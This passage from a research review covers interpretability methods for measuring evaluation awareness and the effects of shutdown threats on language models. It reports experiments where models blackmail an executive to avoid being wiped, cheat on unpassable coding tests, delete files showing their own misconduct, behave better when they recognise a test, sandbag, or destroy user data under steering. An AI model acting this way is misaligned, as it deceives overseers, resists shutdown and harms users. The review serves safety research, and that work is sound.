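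Devbunova trained a standard probe on 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 original user messages of matched length, and a paired probe on all four groups. The table shows how often each layer-24 probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Original user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
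| Reformatted user messages | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe misclassified 94.5% of the reformatted user messages as evaluations, and the results at other layers were nearly identical. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect on its classifications. The probe had therefore learned to detect layout rather than formality.

Some of these classifications are not clear mistakes, though, because a message rewritten as a four-option exam question looks like a test to anyone, and nothing in the text shows that it began as a real request.

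The fall to 7.2% after paired training is weaker evidence than it appears. Opening lines from MuTual are ordinary conversation, with little to mark them as part of a benchmark, yet the paired probe classified every one as an evaluation. It may simply have learned to recognise text from MuTual. It could also have told real benchmark questions from DeepSeek-V3's rewrites by their style or subject. Sahoo and colleagues had the same problem when each type of reasoning came from a different dataset. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are proxies and that the study covers one model and only linear probes.

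AdvBench and HarmBench are two sets of harmful requests used in safety testing, but neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from them as evaluations. A probe trained on exams can miss safety tests, the kind of test that a threat most resembles. The pump prompts described earlier all have the same layout, so a probe that detects only layout would give them similar scores even if the model recognised the shutdown threat as a test.

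*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used Devbunova's prompts to test how well open models could identify evaluations. The study covered 37 models, with 32 usable runs on these prompts. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the prompts that separate format from context, the best AUROC was 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

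Probes in the same study were much more robust to rewording. They kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even as Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at identifying tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. The activations evidently still separated the two groups, but rewriting keeps most of a prompt's subject matter, so the probes may have relied partly on topic.

The cues models use also seem to change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons. In the two largest models, this share fell to about 60%, while remembered benchmarks and inferences about the prompt's purpose made up about 35%.

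A model's written reasons may not match the computation behind its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each input token contributed to the classification. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. If this trend continues in bigger models, giving a threat and its control the same format will not be enough, because the model can infer a test from the situation the threat describes.

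### Recognition that does not appear in the text

Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's output for remarks about being tested. Heidari and colleagues compared this measure with probe scores in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested the probes on real user messages and on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. At the best layer, the probes' AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. In Nemotron3-49B, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that, which suggests this probe was detecting vocabulary.

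GPT-5.4 then rated 3,000 responses from each model to MASK prompts on a scale from 0 (no stated awareness of a test) to 3 (a strategic response to one). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe score and the rating was below 0.19 in every model and layer.

The correlation is low partly because the models so rarely mentioned tests. Suppose a share *p* of responses mentions a test, and we ignore differences among those responses. Even a perfect probe can then reach a rank correlation of only:

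maximum correlation = √(3*p*(1 − *p*))

In Olmo3-32B, 6.1% of responses scored above 0, which gives a maximum of 0.41. In Nemotron3-49B only 0.17% did, so the maximum is 0.07. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, which probably narrowed the range of probe scores.

Comparing the probes with random directions is more informative, because the same limit applies to both. In four of the six models, the best random direction correlated with stated awareness more strongly than the probe did. In Qwen3-32B, one of the two exceptions, the correlation was 0.188 for the probe and 0.134 for the best random direction. The probes were therefore of little use for predicting which responses would mention a test.

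Steering along the probe direction still changed the text. Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the evaluation side and measured how much the average rating rose. The largest rises were about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and sometimes returned empty responses.

At the highest strength, the added vector was as long as a typical activation, which is a very large change. The researchers measured these rises against the unsteered model, so the results do not show how large a rise a random vector of the same length would have caused. Because the vector came from prompts that mention evaluation, it may also have made related words more likely, whether or not the model recognised the prompt as a test.

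Anthropic found a similar gap between internal and stated recognition in Claude Mythos Preview. It used an activation verbaliser, which turns activations into short descriptions, just before each reply in simulated safety audits. The verbaliser showed signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these the model's text did not mention a test. Of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company, seven showed unstated recognition and none showed stated recognition. A probe built from paired prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

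Asking the model whether it is being tested can give a different answer from probing its internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares probe scores with the model's own ratings of how likely each conversation was to be a test. Both measures separated fully simulated scenarios from real coding sessions. Only the ratings distinguished real sessions from scenarios built from them, but the ratings failed on invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. A threat study that uses only one of these measures could miss recognition that the other would detect.

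### Suppressing test recognition

The most direct way to find out whether test recognition affects behaviour is to suppress that recognition. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments in which researchers steered the model away from vectors associated with tests during simulated opportunities for misconduct. Some of the vectors were SAE features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the Assistant was being tested and one stating that it was having a conversation.

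| Evaluation | Stated awareness without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 general misconduct scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the general scenarios, every vector reduced stated awareness, but most led to misaligned actions either in 1–5% of cases or not at all. Ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase. The random features matched the other SAE features in length but were a looser control for the paired-prompt vectors, whose lengths varied.

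Comparing eight misaligned actions in 100 cases with none gives *p* = 0.007 on Fisher's exact test, though this effect was among the largest from several vectors. The result for research sabotage is much weaker, since even three cases in 50 compared with none would give *p* = 0.24.

Test recognition also explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the general scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's rates were lower even with test recognition suppressed. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which with some vectors exceeded Sonnet 4's rate in the general scenarios. The effect can therefore change during training.

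In one scenario, the model could delete files that showed its own misconduct. It refused without mentioning a test, but deleted the files when steering was used to suppress its recognition of tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may have refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so, but also that the steering may have weakened its reasoning.

The researchers tested whether the same features matter without steering, using 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. This is consistent with test recognition having a small effect on the unsteered model, but the feature scores included the tokens of the responses, so they may partly reflect what the model had already done.

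The experiments on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used weaker steering and a different control. Anthropic suppressed vectors for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the test-related vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with human misuse. The controls had smaller or non-significant effects. Self-preservation, the behaviour most relevant to shutdown threats, changed little.

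For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported measurements of test recognition rather than suppression. Its newer models appear to act on test recognition more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model rated internal evidence from audit transcripts. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked test recognition to a specific choice by the model, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, we cannot tell from these figures whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

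Results from open models are less consistent. In the clearest case, described by Devbunova, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then found a direction whose removal suppressed the difference. The method can therefore work when behaviour is known to depend on test recognition, but a threat effect that arises without such training may have several causes.

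Nguyen and colleagues had less success with a model they had told to do badly on purpose. The instruction lowered Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Some relevant SAE features recovered up to 25%, but an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. Without the emoticon comparison, the researchers might have credited the whole improvement to test recognition.

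Steering can also have the opposite effect on safety from the one seen in Claude. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers while the model answered 200 harmful requests. Steering towards evaluation raised the rate of harmful answers by about 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards deployment lowered it by about the same amount. Random vectors had no such effect. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a threat that makes a prompt look like a test will also make the model safer.

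Rewriting a prompt can be more effective than steering at changing whether a model classifies it as a test, especially in small models. Singh and Chaudhary tried both methods on 200 prompts that models strongly identified as tests. Steering changed the classification in 27% of cases on average, rewriting the prompt in 48%, and both together in 71%. These rates describe the models' answers when asked whether they are being tested, so they do not show that behaviour on the original task would change.

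### Adding the check to a threat study

A probe for a threat study has to respond to test cues without responding to threatening words. A researcher can adapt Devbunova's two-by-two design by replacing format with threat. The researcher writes prompts with and without a threat, then makes two versions of each, one with a test cue and one with a cue that suggests ordinary use. The probe is the difference between the average activations for the two cues. Threats appear equally often with both cues, so their average effect cancels. The cues should come in several formats, and the researcher should hold out whole types of cue for testing. An obvious cue, such as a statement that the task is a benchmark, should clearly raise the probe's score on new prompts. If it doesn't, a low score after a threat is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised a test.

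The researcher scores every version of the pump prompt twice, at its closing full stop and just before the reply. It also helps to record how often the model mentions a test and to ask it, in a separate message after the task, how realistic the request seemed. The question has to come last because it strongly suggests a test.

If the shutdown threat and the extra-work warning score similarly on a sensitive probe for test recognition, test recognition is unlikely to explain a difference in behaviour. If the threat scores higher, the researcher can try to make the scores similar, for example by placing both prompts inside a real work session or adding subtle test cues to the extra-work warning.

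Adding the same explicit statement to both prompts is less reliable. In peralice's experiment, the benchmark line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating to 7%, which would leave little room for a threat to reduce it further. Saying that the situation is real can also change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested 35 open models and found that this claim lowered compliance with harmful requests by 5.8 percentage points on average, while mentioning a grader lowered it by 4.8.

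Where matching fails, the researcher can use the test-recognition score to estimate how much of the threat's effect comes from test recognition. Suppose a threat raises the refusal rate from 10% to 30% and the score by 2 units. Suppose also that among prompts without threats, the refusal rate rises by 6 percentage points for each extra unit of the score. Recognition would then account for 2 × 6 = 12 of the 20 points, leaving 8 for the threat's other effects.

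A noisy probe makes this estimate too low. If only 60% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences in recognition, the true slope is 6/0.6 = 10 points per unit, and recognition accounts for all 20 points. The calculation also assumes that test recognition causes the refusals among prompts without threats, but something else, such as how harmful the requests are, could raise both recognition and refusal.

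**Suppressing the concept.** The last step is to repeat the experiment with test recognition suppressed in both the threatening prompt and its control. For the pump prompts, the quantity to calculate is:

change in threat effect = (B − D without suppression) − (B − D with suppression)

Suppression can itself change behaviour, so a researcher who steers the model only on the threatening prompt could mistake that change for part of the threat's effect. Random vectors of equal length are again the matched control.

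This comparison needs many runs because it combines four rates. With rates near 20% and 100 independent runs in each condition, its standard error is about 8 percentage points, as large as the biggest effects of suppression in Sonnet 4.5. With 1,000 runs per condition, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points.

Removing test recognition may also remove part of the threat signal. If the two concept vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, deleting everything along the test-recognition vector reduces a shift along the threat vector by a quarter, as measured by the threat score. The researcher can avoid this by deleting only along the part of the test-recognition vector that is at right angles to the threat vector, though this leaves some test information in place. Reporting both versions is best, because a threat effect that disappears only under full deletion could depend on either concept.

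## Searching for unforeseen differences with sparse autoencoders and text read-outs

Probes for fear and test recognition could both miss the change if a shutdown threat mainly leads a model to treat the task as role-play, or to process it like an urgent message or a legal notice. A search instead compares the model's internals on threatening and control prompts, looking for any difference. Sparse autoencoders provide thousands of features to compare, and newer methods describe an activation in words.

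### How an SAE encodes an activation

The sum introduced earlier, *ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ, is the SAE's decoder, which rebuilds an activation from its feature strengths. The encoder computes those strengths from the activation *h*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*W* contains one row of weights for each feature, and *c* contains one offset for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of *f* are zero, which is why *f* is called a sparse code. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise:

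‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, and a larger *λ* gives a sparser code. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features for each token.

In the earlier toy model, a feature might have weights (0.6, 0.8), an offset of −2 and *b* = 0. For the activation (3, 2), its strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 − 2 = 1.4. For the neutral average (1, 1), the same calculation gives −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. The feature is therefore active on the first prompt but not the second.

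### From 16,000 features to a short list

For the pump prompts, a researcher can record every feature's strength at the closing full stop, then subtract its average for the extra-work warning from its average for the shutdown threat. Testing 16,000 features at a 1% significance threshold yields about 160 false positives even if the threat affects none of them. If 400 features pass, about 40% of them could be false positives.

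The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false hit, usually 5%, by the number of tests. Each feature then needs *p* < 0.05/16,000, or about 0.000003. If a feature is stronger under the threat in all *n* matched pairs of wordings, a two-sided sign test gives *p* = 2/2ⁿ. With ten pairs, the lowest possible *p* is about 0.002, and a feature needs at least 20 pairs to pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false hits among the features that pass. For example, the 100 features with the smallest *p*-values pass if the largest of those values is below 0.05 × 100/16,000, or about 0.0003. Researchers can also discard features that are almost never active, as long as they don't look at which prompts contain threats when choosing them. If 2,000 features remain, a 1% threshold gives about 20 false hits instead of 160.

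The researcher next reads the texts that most strongly activate each surviving feature, including texts unrelated to the experiment, and then repeats the test on new wordings. Of 160 false hits, about 1.6 would pass the 1% threshold again, and only half of those would differ in the same direction. None of these corrections removes a feature that responds to the word "erased", because that word does occur more often in the threats.

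### Words that imitate a concept

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this problem affects supposed "reasoning features". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

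For each remaining feature, a language model wrote counterexamples: text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, since a feature can respond to typical words and still carry other information. But the results show that a large difference in a feature's activation between two sets of text is weak evidence for the feature's label.

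Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs may favour such cues. Suppose reasoning text always produces a signal of size 1 along one direction, because of a word like "wait", and another signal of about the same total size spread over 100 directions, so that each of its components is typically 0.1. In their simplified model, the penalty shrinks every component by *λ*/2 and deletes any smaller than that. With *λ* = 0.4, the cue keeps 80% of its size, while the spread-out signal keeps only about 1% of its squared length.

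A threat study can use the same insertion test. For each candidate feature, the researcher finds which words in the threats activate it most and inserts those words into harmless text, such as a recipe. The table shows how a feature for threats and a feature for the trigger words should each respond.

| Text | Threat feature | Trigger-word feature |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Low | Low |
| Recipe with three random words inserted | Low | Low |
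| Recipe with "erased", "shut" and "wrong" inserted | Low | High |
| "The last model that failed is no longer running" | High | Low |

Real features will often fall in between. If the threat raises a feature's strength by 2.0 and the inserted words raise it by 1.5, vocabulary could account for three-quarters of the rise. The researcher should measure both rises at the same later token. Ma and colleagues instead took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text.

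### Misleading labels and missing features

Before building their pain vectors, Tagliabue and colleagues searched the labelled SAE features of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B for ones related to pain. They made 15 comparisons between types of sentence, such as those about physical pain and those about painless bodily sensation. They took the 50 features that differed most in each comparison and kept those that made the top 50 in at least three comparisons.

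None of the 110 retained features reliably tracked pain. One, labelled "the user is expressing a subjective emotional experience", appeared in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Of seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one was active, in one or two comparisons. None of the seven responded when the researchers put "I am a human in pain" before the pain sentences.

All three models completed all 20 physical-pain sentences with "Pain", so they did have the information. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that pain may be spread over features with other labels, that the SAE may not isolate its direction, or that the models may have no distinct representation of pain. The pain vectors they later found in the same three models are evidence against the last explanation. Failing to find a feature for threats to the model would likewise be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent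 them.

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) selected features by their effect on the output rather than by their labels. They gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 short texts whose writers had reported their own emotions, and asked which of six emotions each text implied. They then took the features most active for each emotion, set them to zero one at a time, and measured how much the score for that emotion's name changed.

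They then kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions. They measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if a feature affects only one emotion and 1 if it affects all six equally. For example, a feature that changes the "fear" score by 2.0 and each of the other five by 0.1 has a normalised entropy of 0.46.

Fear had the fewest selected features per layer and the strongest average effect per feature. Disgust depended on a larger number of weaker features, which often activated together with anger features (average correlation 0.48). In Gemma 2 9B, setting an emotion's selected features to zero changed fewer than 20% of correct answers when done in the earliest layers where such features appeared, but up to about 80% when done in the last layers.

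The effect may be larger in late layers partly because some features there only promote the emotion's name as the next word. The task was to identify a writer's emotion, so a fear feature found this way may not respond to a threat against the model. A threat study could apply the same method to its own task by setting each candidate feature to zero and measuring how the model's answer about the pumps changes.

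In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to study emotion in agents. Their method, E-STEER, represents emotion on three dimensions: pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. To find features for each dimension, they compared prompts with the same task but different emotion labels, took the 50 features that differed most, and kept those that were stable across pairs. They then changed these features at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B without changing the prompt.

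Sun and colleagues report that performance did not rise or fall steadily with emotion, that some emotional settings improved reasoning and safety, and that emotional biases accumulated over an agent's successive decisions. The prompts used to select the features differed in their emotion labels, so some features may respond to those words. An insertion test could check whether they do.

### Features that disappear in another training run

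A feature may also be a product of one particular SAE. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. They ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each was set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run. Across the five most affected models, the average number without a close match ranged from 43.5 to 48, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 features chosen at random.

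The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream, often at the first token. They can concentrate up to 99.9% of a layer's variance in a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, so each training run learns a different combination. These features then dominate the importance ranking.

Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance it explains. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the dominant direction. The SAEs failed to reconstruct 33% of that remainder, but this was only about 0.04% of the total variance, so they still scored 99.96%. A signal about a threat could easily lie in the part they missed.

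Delisle and Tan fixed most of the problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers who use a published SAE can instead exclude features that partly align with the dominant direction. Gemma 2 2B and 9B did not have this problem, so the choice of model also matters.

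Another option is to search individual neurons, the units already present in a model's layers, instead of trained features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons do not change between SAE training runs, but searching them still requires the same corrections and insertion tests.

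### Turning activations into text

SAE features limit a search to a fixed list, and someone has to interpret each feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the list with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. One is the activation verbaliser mentioned earlier.

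The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of one token's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of:

‖*h* − reconstructor(verbaliser(*h*))‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to a smaller error more likely. The trained NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of what always guessing the average activation would give.

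The descriptions can produce a low reconstruction error without being true or even readable. To make them readable from the start, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write summaries imagining what a language model would be "thinking about", and first trained both models on these. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely reduced reconstruction quality, so the descriptions probably did not contain much information in a hidden code.

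One of the paper's cases shows how a read-out can reveal something nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The read-out's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began and suggested the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

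NLAs also did better than SAEs in a test where an AI agent investigated a model with a hidden goal. The researchers had trained the model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify this goal without seeing the training data. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them. However, NLAs trained on a later layer described the habits but did not mention the grading system.

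### Using a read-out in a threat experiment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser often invents details. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a source the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These results cover only claims about the prompt, which a reader can verify, and there is no such check for claims about what the model believes or intends.

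When the prompt contains a shutdown threat, a description that mentions a shutdown shows only that the activation carries information about the prompt. Themes that the prompt does not state, such as role-play or suspicion, are more informative. The researcher can generate several descriptions for each version of the pump prompt, remove anything that reveals the version, and have a grader count the themes. If a theme appears more often after the shutdown threat than after either the server threat or the extra-work warning, the researcher can treat that difference as a hypothesis and test it on new wordings.

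The researchers used a similar count to test whether NLAs can detect unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated a test. This method flagged two of 50 real coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

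The number of tokens sampled strongly affects such a count. If each description has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions per transcript will falsely flag about 5% of transcripts, and at a 1% chance they will flag 39%. A threat study therefore has to sample the same number of tokens in every condition. The rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

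Researchers can also edit a description of the model's activations and test whether the edit changes its behavior. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave more odd numbers than when it was steered with a random vector. In a threat study, the edit could change the target of the threat from the model to the old server, although the reconstructor might not reproduce such a small distinction accurately.

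NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and describing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for several open models, so outside researchers don't have to train their own.

Word-level read-outs are simpler. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to list concepts that the model is poised to put into words. Noisy token positions can distort these maps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that discards most of the noise and filters out spurious words. A list of words is quicker to compare across prompts than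 a page of description, but it gives less context. For example, if "erase" appears near the top of the list, it could reflect fear, a planned reply or the wording of the threat.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved towards monitoring models' activations, partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A threat experiment can tolerate more random error than a safety monitor because it averages over many prompts. But averaging does not help if the verbaliser tends to write about fear whenever an activation represents threatening words.

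## Steering and removing a concept to test whether it drives behaviour

Concept vectors, probes, SAE features and text read-outs can show how a threat changed a model's activations, but testing whether that change affected the answer requires steering the model with the concept or removing the concept from its activations.

### Adding a concept and removing it test different claims

Steering adds the concept to a run without a threat. With *u* for the concept vector scaled to length 1 and *α* for the dose:

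*h*′ = *h* + *αu*

If the behaviour changes, the concept is able to change it.

Removal starts from a run with a threat. It resets the projection along *u* to *m*, the average projection under a matched control prompt:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *m*)*u*

Setting *m* to zero gives full deletion. If the reset shrinks the threat's effect, that effect depended at least partly on this direction.

A study of threat framing needs to test the effect of removing a concept, because its aim is to explain how a real threat changed the behaviour. Adding fear might make a model cut corners even if a real threat has that effect for a different reason, such as implying that nobody will check the work. In that case, steering towards fear would change the behaviour, but removing fear from the threatened run would not.

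Suppose a model sometimes leaves awkward meter readings out of its pump report, and a researcher measures how often under both prompts, with and without a reset of the fear direction. These figures are invented:

| | Extra-work warning | Shutdown threat | Threat effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations unchanged | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Fear reset | 8% | 12% | 4 points |

The reset reduces the threat effect from 20 points to 4, so 16 of the 20 points depended on the fear direction. A researcher who looked only at the threatened runs would overstate the reduction as 18 points, because the reset also takes 2 points off the control prompt.

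Removing a concept may leave behaviour unchanged even when the concept matters, because a later layer may recover the information by attending to the threat again or by reading it from another direction. Removal can also change behaviour for the wrong reason if the vector overlaps with a different concept. The fear and pain vectors of Tagliabue and colleagues overlapped when they were built against the same neutral baseline.

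### Steering Claude towards desperation and calm

The best-known steering result in a threatening situation comes from the blackmail scenario that Sofroniew and colleagues ran on an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before steering, they found that the model blackmailed more often on versions of the prompt with higher "desperate" scores and less often on versions with higher "calm" scores.

They then steered the model throughout the scenario. In the version they describe most fully, company emails reveal that the AI assistant will be wiped at 5 pm and that only Kyle, the executive having an affair, can stop this. The table shows blackmail rates at strength 0.05, meaning the added vector was 5% as long as an average activation at that layer.

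| Change to activations | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so how pleasant an emotion is cannot explain the results by itself. Subtracting "nervous" raised the rate, and the model's reasoning then contained few moral reservations.

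Adding the "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model instead told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Subtracting "calm" at the same strength often led to the same disclosure, which the researchers did not count as blackmail. If researchers count only one kind of misconduct, they can mistake a switch to another kind for an improvement.

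The differences between emotions are a partial control, because all these vectors came from the same method. Sofroniew and colleagues also tried vectors built from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, and these had modest or insignificant effects on blackmail. However, the blackmail results do not include random vectors of the same length. This matters most for the reductions to 0%, since almost any disturbance might disrupt a plan that the model carries out only 22% of the time. A rise to 72% is harder to explain this way, but random vectors are needed to test that explanation.

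Subtracting "desperate" is the closest the experiment comes to a removal test, because the scenario contains a threat to the model. But the researchers subtracted a fixed amount instead of resetting the score to its level under a matched prompt, which may have pushed the score below any level an ordinary prompt produces. They also don't report steering on a version in which Kyle plans to wipe something other than the assistant. The result shows that blackmail in this scenario is sensitive to the "desperate" direction, but not how much of the blackmail the threat caused by activating that direction.

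A similar experiment used seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted "desperate" at strength 0.1, and in about 70% when they added it at the same strength. Both rates come from steered runs, so the increase over unsteered behaviour is smaller. In one of the tasks, the model cheated in 30% of unsteered runs. That rate rose to 100% with "desperate" added at strength 0.05 and fell to 0% with it subtracted. Across all seven tasks, the model cheated in about 65% of runs when the researchers subtracted "calm" and about 10% when they added it.

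The pressure in these tasks came from failing tests, not from a threat to the model, and the results again include no steering with random vectors. But they show that a researcher can't rely on the model's text to reveal an emotional influence. The model cheated in calm, methodical prose when steered towards "desperate", whereas when steered away from "calm" it wrote in capitals and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat.

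### Steering with pain, fear and sadness

Tagliabue and colleagues ran a larger set of controls. They gave Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters a choice between two buttons, described each button's effect, and required the model to answer with a button's name. The released versions mostly replied that an AI does not feel pain, so the researchers first fine-tuned all three to stop giving that answer. The choice rates therefore do not describe the released versions, but comparisons between conditions remain valid.

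With the pain vector added, the models chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, even when the button offered nothing in return. Without steering, they did so in 0% to 5%. The table gives some of the results, including those for comparison vectors of the same length. All rows except the second are for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
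|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| The same choice, 72B model | 0% | 11% | 22% | 54% | 51% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
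| Give a low-effort answer, or a thorough one | 3% | 10% | 14% | 5% | 15% |

The fear column is the most relevant to threats. In the 32B model, steering with the fear vector did not produce destructive choices more often than steering with random vectors. The same researchers also found that shutdown threats raised the fear score much more than the pain score. If a shutdown threat acts mainly through fear, these results give little reason to expect it to cause destructive choices.

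The sadness vector had a similar effect to the pain vector when the alternative was to do nothing, but a much less similar one when the alternative was to turn on a lamp. The researchers might have concluded that any low mood has this effect if they hadn't tested the lamp alternative, or attributed the whole effect to pain if they hadn't tested the sadness vector.

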